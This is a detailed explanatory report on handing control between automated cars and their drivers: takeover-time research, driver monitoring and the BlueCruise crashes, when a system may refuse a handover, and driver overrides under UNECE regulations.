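Drivers with a longer time budget are slower to take over because they use some of the time to check the mirrors, adjust their seat and look at the traffic. Zhang and colleagues drew on earlier research that separates a driver's ability to act quickly from the motivation to do so, and advised engineers not to treat a low average takeover time as a goal in itself.

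The same distinction may explain why the researchers found no consistent effect of age, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers react more slowly, but they may also be more cautious and start sooner.

The size of the handheld effect is less certain than the table suggests. In a statistical model that accounted for other differences between the experiments, holding a device increased takeover time by about half a second, from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds. Still, Zhang and colleagues found an increase with every method they used, and they recommended that drivers not do handheld tasks if a takeover could be urgent. Regulation 157's automatic shutdown of films and games does not cover handheld devices.

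In their review, first posted in 2025, Liang and colleagues found that the fixed time budgets researchers recommended ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the researchers judged success differently. One team looked for a safe but efficient takeover and accepted ten seconds. Another asked older people, who preferred 45 seconds to 15. Across the recommended budgets, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00. On these figures, most of a good time budget is for what the driver does after starting to act.

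The review also describes Zhang and colleagues' 520 figures as takeover cases, but each figure is an average for a group of drivers. Individual drivers must vary more widely than these averages do.

Liang and colleagues also propose that outcomes improve as the time budget grows and then get worse, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm or return to what they were doing. The improvement has good support, but the case for a later decline is weaker because the decline they describe is mainly in efficiency and comfort, with safety staying high. The curve is a hypothesis that they set out experiments to test, and it gives regulators little reason to shorten the warning before a planned exit.

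### Why an average misleads a designer

Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but a small number take much longer. Statisticians often describe lopsided data like this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve.

Suppose, for illustration, that takeover times have a median of 2.5 seconds and that their natural logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average takeover time is then 2.8 seconds. The natural logarithm of 7/2.5 is 1.03, which puts seven seconds 1.03/0.5 = 2.06 standard deviations above the middle of the curve. About 2% of drivers therefore need more than seven seconds, and about 0.3% need more than ten.

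Small changes in the assumptions alter these shares a great deal.

| Assumed distribution | Over 7 s | Over 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Median 2.5 s, log standard deviation 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Median 3.5 s, same log standard deviation | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Median 2.5 s, log standard deviation 0.6 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary bell curve with the first row's mean and spread | 0.3% | 0.0001% |

Using a handheld device might add roughly one second to the median time, which would multiply the share of drivers who need more than ten seconds by about six. A designer who knew only the average and the spread, and assumed a bell curve as in the last row, would expect one driver in a million to need more than ten seconds, but the first row implies almost 3,000 in a million.

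The outcome for these slow drivers depends on the type of time budget. If the budget is seven seconds until a collision and the car does nothing to help, 2% of drivers crash without having acted, and another 2% begin to act with less than a second left. If the budget is ten seconds before the car begins a safe stop, the car starts braking to a halt for the slowest 0.3%. This is much better than a crash but still a hazard on a motorway, and with 100,000 requests a day it would happen about 280 times a day.

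Eriksson and colleagues suggested designing for drivers between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as designers of seats and controls often do. In the example, the 95th percentile is 5.7 seconds, which is better than designing for the average but still leaves out the slowest 5% of drivers. Being left out is more serious here than with a seat, because someone who doesn't fit a seat can usually choose another car, while a driver who responds slowly on one occasion may already be heading for the obstacle.

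The example depends on its assumptions. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their 520 averages better than an ordinary bell curve, but these were group averages, and individual drivers' times may be distributed differently. They also warned that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and that their analysis could not determine what time budget is safe.

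### Fitting the time budget to the driver

If drivers differ so much, a car might give each one the time they need. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) explored this in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, using a stationary simulator at Delft University of Technology with 57 participants. The automation drove at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. Each participant took over nine times, in traffic of 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre and at three levels of mental load.

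The mental load came from an n-back task, in which participants watched a blue box move around a screen and pressed a button when it returned to its position n steps earlier. When n was 2, they had to remember the last two positions and update them constantly. Between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started, they heard three beeps and the words "Please Take Over!" They always had seven seconds to respond, and had to stop the task, steer around a collision ahead and return to their lane.

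None of the drivers crashed. Heavier traffic made every measure worse, with drivers braking harder, steering more sharply and feeling more at risk. The memory task made them less satisfied with their driving and brought them closer to a collision, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered. Performance levelled off when the buffer reached five to six seconds.

Because the time budget was always seven seconds, the buffer was seven seconds minus the takeover time. A buffer of five to six seconds therefore means that the driver acted within one or two seconds. The experiment shows that people who started sooner did better, which could be because they had more time left or because they were more alert and skilful to begin with. It does not show that giving slower drivers more time would make them perform as well as those who started sooner.

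The researchers also asked people how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds, and those who had taken longer to act wanted longer budgets. Liang and colleagues used these answers to derive a rule in which the car predicts the takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is more. The rule matched people's preferences better than a fixed seven seconds, with an average error 13% lower.

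The rule is best treated as a first step, partly because no driver experienced an adapted budget. The comparison with seven seconds is also an easy test, because nearly any longer budget would suit people who wanted more time. A fixed nine seconds might have done about as well. The rule can also give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one at 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40.

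The rule would often give drivers less time than Regulation 157, because it gives ten seconds or more only when the predicted takeover time is at least 4.7 seconds, far above the usual average. The rule and the regulation refer to different deadlines, but a manufacturer could still use such a rule to argue for a shorter wait.

Adaptation would also require the car to estimate how long the driver needs in the current traffic, using cabin sensors and perhaps her past responses, and to decide how much margin to add in case the estimate is wrong. If it predicts two seconds for a driver who needs six, the rule gives her 8.35 seconds, which leaves her little more than two seconds to act. Such errors would most affect drivers who look ready but are not. Liang and colleagues' review describes signals from cameras that watch a driver's gaze as ready for use in one place and as still emerging in another.

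Such errors strengthen the case for keeping a fixed minimum time that the car can lengthen but not shorten. When an obstacle appears suddenly, the car may have no extra time to give, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not meant for such emergencies.

### How far the results apply to real roads

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only 5 of Zhang and colleagues' 129 experiments used a real car. People may respond more slowly in a simulator because they can't get hurt, and the Southampton comparison is consistent with that.

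Expectation has the opposite effect. Participants in takeover experiments know that a request is coming, and they have often practised. Those in Delft had a ten-minute practice drive and then nine requests, each within a minute of the automation starting. The Tesla drivers were told to hand over or take back control every 30 to 45 seconds. A driver on a real motorway may have gone weeks without a takeover. According to the meta-analysis, drivers are one second faster on their second takeover than on their first.

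Records from automated cars on public roads show very short takeover times. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for the 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers in their review. These times may reflect the drivers more than the road. Google, for example, reported an average of 0.84 seconds over 272 events, but its drivers were professionals testing prototypes, a very different situation from that of a fallback user watching a film.

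Another distortion is that the published averages leave out drivers who never respond, because they have no takeover time. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the averages too low.

Sleep and fatigue are harder to study this way. The experiments with closed eyes found a delay of about 1.2 seconds, but the volunteers were not necessarily asleep. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which tired drivers who had five seconds to take over braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing than alert ones. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness or the length of the automated drive in their comparison of studies, because the original papers often did not report them.

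The periods of automated driving were also short, lasting about 14 minutes in Gold and colleagues' experiment, six minutes in the regular handovers at Leeds and at most a minute in Delft. Drivers could be much drowsier after two hours on a quiet motorway. Long-term use could improve or worsen takeovers, since people may become practised at them or may trust the system so much that they stop preparing for them.

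These problems make the averages more trustworthy than the extremes. Most alert drivers will probably steer or brake well within ten seconds, on a real road as in a simulator. The estimate that only 0.3% will take longer than that is much less reliable, because the experiments rarely included the drivers most likely to do so, such as those who are asleep or ill.

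## Whether the driver is ready, and whether the system may refuse to hand over

Driver readiness means being present, awake, attentive and able enough to drive. Before it hands over control, a car most needs to detect drivers who are asleep, drunk or ill. It has to infer readiness from outward signs, and some kinds of unreadiness produce very few signs.

### What sensors can and cannot detect

| State of the driver | Useful signals | What they miss |
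|---|---|---|
| Presence | Weight on the seat, belt buckle, a face on camera | Whether the person can reach the controls; a heavy bag can fool a seat sensor |
| Wakefulness | Blinking, eye closure, head movement | Drowsiness before the eyes start to close; eyes behind dark glasses |
| Attention | Direction of gaze and head, hands on the wheel | A driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else |
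| Understanding | Mirror checks, as a hint | Whether she noticed the motorcycle, or knows which system is on |
| Fitness to drive | Slumped posture, very erratic steering | Moderate drunkenness, many illnesses, the effects of medicines |

Control inputs are less useful for detecting tiredness in an automated car than in an ordinary one. When a person steers by hand, software can look for the long pauses and sudden corrections typical of a tired driver. A Level 3 car cannot collect this evidence while the system is steering, which is also when the driver has least to keep her awake.

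Hands on the wheel are weak evidence of attention. Regulation 79 only requires an assistance system to check that the driver is holding the wheel, according to the European Transport Safety Council's article *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*. A driver reading a phone with one hand on the wheel would pass this check. If the driver lets go, the system may wait up to 15 seconds before giving the first warning.

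A camera that tracks a driver's gaze can detect that she is looking at her phone, but not that she is daydreaming. In its introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems look for physical signs and cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement. The regulation defines driver disengagement as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. Most of those abilities are mental, so the system has to infer them from physical signs. Because the definition depends on what the system determines, a driver whose daydreaming goes undetected does not count as disengaged.

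A driver's understanding is even harder to measure, because it covers both the traffic and the car. Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, a report for the Dutch government, trace mode confusion to three causes. A driver may misread what the system is doing, hold wrong beliefs about what it can do, or fail to see the danger in either. Researchers measure this confusion with questionnaires, reaction times, heart rate and eye tracking, but van der Ploeg and colleagues conclude that no single method captures it fully. A slow reaction, for example, may come from fatigue instead. A car on a motorway cannot use questionnaires, so it has even less evidence of what its driver understands.

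Fitness to drive changes more slowly than wakefulness or attention. A loud warning can wake a sleeping driver or bring a distracted driver's eyes back to the road within seconds, but no handover time budget is long enough for a drunk driver to sober up.

### The readiness tests in the rules

Regulation 157 applies one test while the system is driving and a different one when the driver takes over. The first, in paragraph 6.1 of the United Nations text, is whether the driver is available. The system must check the seat and belt, and it must also judge the driver unavailable unless at least two separate criteria have each shown within the last 30 seconds that she is available. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. Manufacturers choose the criteria and must justify them with evidence.

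The system must warn the driver immediately if it judges them unavailable or can monitor fewer than two criteria for availability. If the driver does not respond suitably within 15 seconds, the system must issue a takeover request.

Under these limits, a car can travel a long way with its driver asleep. Suppose she falls asleep just after a blink and a head movement have satisfied both criteria. The system may take 30 seconds to judge her unavailable and another 15 to issue the request, and it then normally waits at least ten before starting a safe stop. At 130 km/h the car covers almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds, plus about 163 metres of braking. A good camera could shorten this, because the system is allowed to judge her unavailable before the 30 seconds are up. The delay is harmless unless she has to take over during that minute.

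The availability test is lenient because a fallback user may be watching a film. A drunk person who is awake would probably pass it.

If the driver responds to a takeover request only by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm from her gaze or head movements that she is attentive before it hands over control. It does not have to make this check if she uses the off control, or if she brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel. If she steers, the force and duration needed to override the system must vary with her attentiveness, among other things, so a manufacturer can make it harder for an inattentive driver to take over by steering.

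Paragraph 6.2.2.3.8.1(b) of the draft Regulation 185 also has a gaze criterion, which refers to a gaze directed to "the driving task relevant area". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Transport Safety Council, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Canada proposed guidance in April 2026 that divides this area into zones. The zones are the windscreen, the left and right windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, the user may need to look at only one zone or at several.

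The proposal improves on Regulation 157 by including the side windows, since the regulation's gaze criteria cover only the road ahead and the mirrors. Most drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment changed lanes without looking over their shoulder, and a system that checked for a look through the side window could detect the omission. Including the instrument display is more doubtful, because a driver who has looked only at the speedometer has learned nothing about the traffic. A look at the display should not be enough by itself. The summary of the proposal gives no minimum time for a look.

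*L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), first published in a Beijing business newspaper, reports that China's GB 44721-2026 requires Level 3 systems to monitor the driver's ability to take over. The article gives no criteria or time limits for this monitoring. "Ability to take over" could cover more than "availability" in Regulation 157, including fitness to drive, depending on how the testing bodies interpret it.

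### What monitoring missed in two Ford crashes

The best-documented recent failures involve Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads but requires them to keep watching, and a camera monitors their faces. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on its investigation of two crashes from early 2024 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In each, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise active ran into stationary vehicles at highway speed.

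On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mach-E in San Antonio hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. According to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*, the Ford's driver was looking at the infotainment display just before the impact, at 74 mph (119 km/h). An attentive driver could avoid the Honda. The NTSB reported that a witness told investigators she had changed lanes to do so and then saw the collision in her mirror.

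On 3 March another Mach-E struck two stationary cars in a work zone in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. The NTSB concluded that the crash happened because the Mach-E's driver failed to respond, owing to alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It found that the driver was distracted because they relied too much on the system and misused it. The car was travelling about 27 mph (43 km/h) over the speed limit, and the NTSB also faulted Ford for letting the system operate at such a speed.

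Collision Repair Mag reported that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before the impacts. The NTSB concluded that Ford's driver monitoring does not effectively address distraction and disengagement, according to CBT News, and called for monitoring that detects distraction better.

Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. That finding and the criticism can both be true. Van der Ploeg and colleagues explain that engineers have a separate standard, Safety of the Intended Functionality, for systems that cause danger while working exactly as designed. A monitor that allows a dangerous glance at a screen, or that cannot detect alcohol, is an example of such a system.

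Calculating how often the monitoring fails would require a count of the times drivers looked away or dozed without the system detecting it. Two crashes don't provide that count, and neither does Ford's claim, reported by Dnistran in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, that drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise. The crash count is also uncertain. The NTSB noted that no federal rule requires these systems to record data during crashes, so manufacturers often cannot report crashes properly.

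### Why the accuracy of an alarm matters

Published tests of production cars do little to fill this gap. Van der Ploeg and colleagues studied mode confusion in pilot tests of a BMW that offers both Level 2 and Level 3 driving, but did not measure how accurately the car assessed its driver. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a technical specification for Level 2, gives engineers common terms for comparing methods but sets no technical requirements.

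Regulators are also debating what a test of drowsiness monitoring should measure. GlobalAutoRegs reports that CLEPA, which represents European car-parts suppliers, wants the tests to include people with ordinary glasses and facial hair, which can hide the features a camera needs to detect. CLEPA sees no need for tests to measure specificity, the share of alert drivers for whom the monitor correctly raises no alarm, or positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct.

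This position is reasonable for a system that only issues warnings, since a false alarm is mostly a nuisance. But if an alarm can stop the system from handing over control, both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are essential. As an invented example, say 1 in 100 drivers is dangerously drowsy when a handover is due, and a monitor detects 90% of these drivers but also flags 5% of the alert ones. Among 10,000 drivers, it would flag 90 of the 100 drowsy ones and 495 of the 9,900 alert ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, would be correct, so a car that refused to hand over after every alarm would mostly be refusing people who could drive.

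A second check would help a great deal if it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's. It would flag 81 of the 90 drowsy drivers again but only about 25 of the 495 alert ones, so about 77% of the drivers flagged twice would be drowsy. However, the mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. If a driver's glasses cause the camera to misread her eyes once, they will probably do so again a minute later and on her next trip.

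### The argument for refusing

A system should give control only to someone able to drive, so if it detects that the driver is not able, it should keep control or stop. This argument is appealing, since no one would expect a human co-driver to give the wheel to a sleeping colleague. But it assumes that the system has judged the driver correctly and that keeping control or stopping is safer than letting her drive.

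Regulation 157 mostly takes a different approach. When the system judges a driver unavailable, it eventually issues a takeover request to that same driver. The request also tests her availability. A proper response shows that she is available, and if she doesn't give one, the car stops. The regulation allows the system to resist a driver who actively takes control only in limited ways. The system may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre, and it may weaken or suppress an input that would put the car at imminent risk of a collision.

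The argument works best for a drowsy driver. Suppose a takeover request for her exit wakes her, and she grips the wheel and looks straight ahead. She passes the attention check, although people can be groggy for some time after waking. The car may have good evidence that she isn't ready, because the camera recorded her closed eyes moments earlier, but the attention check in Regulation 157 does not require the system to take that into account. Keeping control has little downside while the automation is working. If the motorway beyond her exit is still within the operational design domain, the car could drive past the exit and give her several more minutes to wake up. The system only needs to delay the handover until she has stayed alert for a while.

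A drunk driver who asks for control presents a harder problem. The reason for refusing is stronger, since she has no right to drive drunk and waiting a few minutes will not make her fit, but the evidence that she is unfit is much weaker. She is awake, with her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road, so she would probably pass both of Regulation 157's tests. If the car cannot measure alcohol, the premise that the system detects her unfitness is false.

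Even a car that could measure how drunk a driver was would need to do more than ignore her request to take over. She could physically override the system. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that a Tesla driver did this by pressing the accelerator to full speed before a fatal crash in June 2026. If the car resisted her and made a safe stop, Regulation 157 would require the system to switch off at the end of it. The regulation prevents the car from moving away without manual input, but she could supply that input and drive off drunk. An effective refusal would therefore have to continue after the car has stopped.

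A drunk driver may also try to switch the automation on while driving by hand. Regulation 157 forbids the system to start unless the driver is available to take over. If a car applied this rule to drunkenness, it would leave the drunk driver in control, which is more dangerous on that trip because the automation would almost certainly drive better. Regulators may still prefer the rule, because people who expected the car to take over might drink more readily before a trip.

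Refusing to hand over control can cause a crash if the system wrongly judges the driver unfit. Suppose a driver is wearing sunglasses, so the system cannot detect her eyes and classifies her as asleep. A ladder slides off the van ahead, and she brakes before the system detects it. If the system ignored her braking, its error would cause the crash. Regulation 157 avoids this by letting the driver override the system whenever she brakes harder than it does, even if it classifies her as inattentive. Any rule on refusal should keep that exception. Unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end crash, but braking is also some evidence that the driver is awake and has seen something.

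If the system itself is failing, refusing to hand over may be wrong even when the driver is unfit. A car that has lost most of its sensors may be unable to keep driving or to stop safely, and a drowsy human who can see the road may be the better choice. Regulation 157 lets manufacturers adopt different strategies for severe failures, provided they declare them and an assessor examines whether they allow a safe transfer. If only the driver monitoring fails, the car can still drive well but can no longer detect whether the driver is ready. The regulation then requires a warning followed, if necessary, by a takeover request. Refusing control in that situation could keep out a driver who is ready, only because a camera is broken.

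### How sure the system should be

These cases suggest a better premise, that the system should withhold control when doing so is safer than handing over, given how likely the driver is to be unable to drive. The system could withhold control from an able driver or give it to an unable one, and the probability of inability needed to justify withholding control depends on how harmful each error would be.

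Let *A* be the risk when an able driver takes over, *U* the risk when an unable driver does, and *W* the risk when the system withholds control and drives on or stops. Let *p* be the probability that the driver is unable, given what the monitor has measured. Handing over then has an average risk of *pU* + (1 − *p*)*A*. Withholding is safer when that average is greater than *W*, which is the case when

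*p* > (*W* − *A*) / (*U* − *A*)

Withholding control from an able driver adds a risk of *W* − *A*, and giving control to an unable one adds a risk of *U* − *W*. The threshold is the first added risk divided by the sum of the two.

Suppose the risk is 1 unit with an able driver and 21 with an unable one. The threshold then depends on what the system can do instead of handing over.

| What the system can do | Risk (*W*) | Withhold if the chance that the driver is unable exceeds |
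|---|---|---|
| Drive on normally | 2 | 5% |
| Stop on the hard shoulder | 5 | 20% |
| Stop in a motorway lane | 11 | 50% |
| Carry on with badly damaged sensors | 25 | No threshold: always hand over |

The monitor in the earlier example was right in about 15% of its alarms. After one alarm, a car that can drive on normally should keep control, while a car that can only stop should hand over. If a second, independent check raised the probability that the driver was not ready to 77%, even stopping in a motorway lane would be safer than handing over. A car that can keep driving can therefore refuse to hand over on weaker evidence, and it also has time to gather more.

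The calculation treats drivers as either able or unable to take over, though ability is a matter of degree. Nobody has measured these risks well enough to put real numbers in the formula. The calculation also leaves out a driver's authority over her own car, which would be a reason to set a higher threshold than safety alone requires.

According to 蔺, the Chinese standard requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. While a system meets that standard within its domain, *W* is no higher than *A* and the threshold is zero or below, so safety alone gives no reason to hand over, even to an able driver. There has to be another reason, usually that the driver wants to drive or that the domain is about to end.

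As the car nears the end of its domain, it loses the option of driving on, and *W* rises to the risk of a stop. The threshold rises with it, so a car that rightly refused to hand over to a driver of doubtful readiness two kilometres before her exit might have to accept her at the last moment, when the only alternative is to stop in a lane. A manufacturer can avoid this by having the system check the driver well before she has to take over, while it can still wait, check again or choose a better place to stop.

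## When the driver overrides the system

A driver who wants control before a takeover request can override the system, switch it off or ask it to hand over. These actions leave the car in different states.

Paragraph 2.13 of the United Nations text of Regulation 157 defines an override as driver input that takes priority over the system's steering or speed control while the system is still active. For example, a driver overrides the system if she brakes with her hands off the wheel. Deactivation switches the system off, as when she presses the off control while holding the wheel. If the driver asks for a handover, the system keeps driving until the transfer is complete, and it may have to check her readiness first. If she uses the indicator, the system issues a takeover request, presumably because a driver who signals a turn wants to drive.

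UNECE Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, defines an override as any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes through the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission. Because the override is temporary, the assistance may return when the driver stops intervening.

### Telling an intended input from a knock

The software has to ignore accidental inputs, such as a knee bumping the steering wheel or a water bottle rolling against a pedal, but still respond when a driver swerves around an obstacle.

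A sensor in the steering column can measure how hard someone twists the wheel, and software can time how long the twist lasts. A bump from a knee is strong but brief, while a hand resting on the rim pulls weakly for a long time. A deliberate turn is usually strong and sustained. Paragraph 6.3.1 of Regulation 157 therefore requires a threshold with both a force and a duration. The regulation gives no figures, so manufacturers choose their own and must justify them to the assessors.

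A high threshold filters out more knocks but delays real overrides. If the driver has to apply force for half a second, a car at 130 km/h travels 18 metres before her steering takes effect.

The threshold must also vary with the driver's attentiveness, so a system may require a firmer turn from someone watching a film. Attention is useful evidence of intent, but the system's measure of it can be out of date in an emergency. If the camera needs a second to confirm where the driver is looking, a driver who has just looked up and swerved still counts as inattentive, and the car would resist her steering most strongly when she urgently needs to steer.

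The driver's braking takes priority if it slows the car more than the system does, or if it holds the car at a standstill. Gentler braking still starts a takeover request if it passes a threshold meant to exclude accidental presses. The regulation leaves this threshold to the manufacturer too.

### What each control does

Under Regulation 157, the effect of an input depends largely on whether the driver is holding the wheel.

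| Input | Holding the wheel | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Steering past the threshold | Takes priority and switches the system off | A knee could take priority, but the system stays on |
| Braking harder than the system | Takes priority and switches the system off | Takes priority; the system keeps steering and issues a takeover request |
| Pressing the accelerator | May take priority, within limits; if so, switches the system off | May take priority, within limits; the system keeps steering and issues a takeover request |
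| Using the indicator | Starts a takeover request | Starts a takeover request |

If the commuter brakes for the falling ladder with her hands in her lap, the car slows, stays in its lane and issues a takeover request. She can complete the handover by gripping the wheel and looking ahead. If she lifts her foot and returns to her message instead, the request continues, because the system cannot withdraw it. After at least ten seconds the car begins a safe stop, even though the ladder is far behind. If she accidentally flicked the indicator past the threshold and ignored the request, the result would be the same.

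This can be a nuisance, but it means the system keeps steering when the driver only touches a pedal. If braking alone switched the system off, as it does with ordinary cruise control, nobody would be steering when a driver braked with her hands off the wheel.

The regulation also sets different rules for the two pedals. Hard braking must override the system, apart from a narrow exception for inputs that would cause a crash. The regulation allows the accelerator to override the system but doesn't require it, and pressing the accelerator must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements. A driver therefore cannot use the accelerator to push an active system past its maximum speed or too close to the car ahead. The difference is sensible because pressing the accelerator by mistake is usually more dangerous than pressing the brake by mistake.

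### The case for an override that always works

The driver may see something the system misses, which is one reason to let her override it in every case. She might notice that the straps on a lorry's load are working loose and slow down before anything falls. The system may have no category for a loose strap, and by the time it detects an object in the lane, stopping may be much harder.

An override is most valuable when it works independently of the system it overrides, partly because that system can fail. A fault that hides an obstacle from the software can also make the software misjudge the driver's response to it. If the car needs the software's approval before it obeys the driver, that one fault can block both the software's response to the obstacle and the driver's.

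The remaining argument is that a person who is responsible for what a car does needs the power to change what it does. This applies fully to Level 2, where Regulation 171 makes the driver responsible throughout and defines the system's role as assistance that does not limit the driver's ability to intervene at any time.

At Level 3 the argument from responsibility is weaker, because the system performs the whole dynamic driving task and the fallback user may be watching a film. The other two arguments still apply, but they support braking better than steering or accelerating. A driver who brakes for a danger that only she has seen gains time, and if she is wrong, she usually just slows the car needlessly, whereas she may hit somebody if she swerves.

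### From a driver in control to a driver on paper

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which sets basic traffic rules for its member countries, requires that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". By 2013 governments and carmakers were asking whether modern assistance systems were compatible with this requirement. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) records that Germany and OICA, the international carmakers' association, each proposed new wording, and that the UN vehicle-rules forum invited them to combine their proposals.

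The result was Article 8(5bis), in force since March 2016. Under it, a system satisfies the old rule if it complies with the UN's technical rules for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. An override is therefore compulsory only for systems that don't comply with the UN rules, although people often describe the article as simply requiring one. For other systems, the treaty leaves the matter to the technical rules, and Regulation 157 then included an override of its own.

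Article 8(5bis) still assumed that somebody was driving. In UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), eight countries, including France, Sweden and Russia, proposed Article 34bis to address this. Under the article, which took effect in July 2022, the requirement for a driver counts as satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the technical rules and with the country's own law on how such vehicles operate. The article does not mention an override.

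The countries kept the old requirement and created a legal fiction to satisfy it. They limited its effect to the territory of each country that allows automated driving, so that no country has to accept driverless vehicles just because its neighbour does.

National law can be stricter than the treaty. Traffic Technology Today's *Federal government approves draft law enabling autonomous driving in Germany* reported that a German draft law required the driver to be able to override or deactivate the system instantly at any time. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says that current German law allows Level 3 driving if the driver uses the system as intended and can take back control at any time. Germany has had a separate legal framework for driverless Level 4 vehicles since 2021.

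### Inputs that would cause a crash

The introduction to Regulation 157 also states that the driver can override the system at any time. Under an exception in paragraph 6.3.6, the system may reduce or suppress the effect of any driver input if it has detected an imminent collision risk caused by that input. The exception does not require the system to do so, and it does not cover input that is merely clumsy or illegal.

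A collision risk is imminent if the car cannot avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 m/s². A car closing on a vehicle ahead at *v* metres a second needs a gap of *v*²/10 metres to avoid a collision by braking at that rate, ignoring the delay before braking and any change in the other vehicle's speed. Suppose a panicked driver swerves into the next lane behind a lorry travelling 10 metres a second (36 km/h) more slowly. The critical gap is 10 metres. If the lorry is 15 metres ahead, her steering must take priority, even though the manoeuvre is unpleasant, but if it is 8 metres ahead, the system may restrict her steering.

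The case for suppressing the driver's input is even clearer when she swerves towards a car directly alongside, because the cars may touch in less than a second. She may see the other car no better than the system does, and she has no right to endanger the people in it. Suppression is justified here if the system has judged the situation correctly.

A driver may swerve because a stationary lorry is blocking her lane and the system has missed it. The system would then detect only the collision her swerve was about to cause, and would hold the car on course for the lorry. Paragraph 6.3.6 does not require the system to brake when it suppresses a swerve, but a careful design would do so, because the swerve is some evidence of danger ahead and braking reduces the severity of any crash the car cannot avoid.

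A passenger may also grab the wheel. Regulation 157 refers only to inputs by the driver, but a sensor in the steering column cannot identify whose hands are on the wheel. Suppose the driver is reading on her phone and a passenger pulls the wheel during an argument. If the pull passes the threshold and the system attributes it to the driver, the system switches off. When the passenger lets go, nobody is steering, because the driver is still looking at her phone. A higher threshold for inattentive drivers helps, and so could a camera that checks whether the driver's arms have moved. A passenger might also grab the wheel because the driver has collapsed, but a Level 3 system would keep driving and eventually stop by itself, so it can still resist the pull. At Level 2, or when the driver is steering by hand, the passenger's help could be essential.

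Regulation 157 protects against an unnoticed press of the accelerator. A light touch has no effect, a firmer one triggers a takeover request that alerts the driver, and the system can suppress the input if it would cause a collision. Suppressing the input could also help a driver who means to brake but presses the wrong pedal. Level 2 systems offer less protection because the driver can override the speed control by pressing the accelerator while the system keeps steering, as happened in the 2019 Florida crash that led to the lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla*.

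The exception in paragraph 6.3.6 also covers braking. A driver who brakes hard for no reason could be hit from behind. However, the regulation defines imminent risk by what the car's own braking can avoid, a definition poorly suited to rear-end collisions. The system would also have to be confident that the driver had misjudged the road ahead. In almost every case, manufacturers would do best not to let the system interfere with the driver's braking.

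Suppression also leaves the system on, whereas steering that is not suppressed switches it off. A driver who has just turned the wheel hard may therefore believe that she is driving when she is not. Regulation 157 does not require a signal to tell her that her input has been suppressed, but one would be useful.

### The UN debate on suppressing controls

The negotiators of Regulation 185 had to decide how far a system may resist its user across a much wider range of vehicles. According to a document list from GlobalAutoRegs, China proposed changes to the draft's provision on suppressing controls in June 2025 and made a separate proposal on the state of the controls. The argument continued after the June 2026 vote, but it has shifted from single inputs to the whole process of switching the system off.

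According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in October 2026 that a system must respond to a user who asks to switch it off, though not necessarily by switching off. For ADSF-2 features, which need no fallback user, the system would start to switch off only if it could assess the user as available to drive. The sponsors worried that readers could take the existing text to require a handover whenever a user asked for one.

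Under the proposal, the system could also abandon a handover that the user had requested and resume driving. It would have to tell her promptly that it had done so and why. During the transfer, it could take back full control if the vehicle was not under safe control. This goes further than the exception in Regulation 157, which applies to an input that is about to cause a collision. The system might take control back from an unsteady driver well before a collision was imminent.

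These proposals are reasonable for a passenger in a Level 4 car. The car can complete the journey or stop without her, so she loses little by waiting. A drowsy passenger who pressed the off button also would not suddenly become the driver. The case is weaker for a fallback user who takes over because the system has made a mistake, since the same mistake could cause the system to classify her driving as unsafe. If regulators adopt the proposals, they should at least preserve her ability to brake.

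### Disabled brakes and vehicles without pedals

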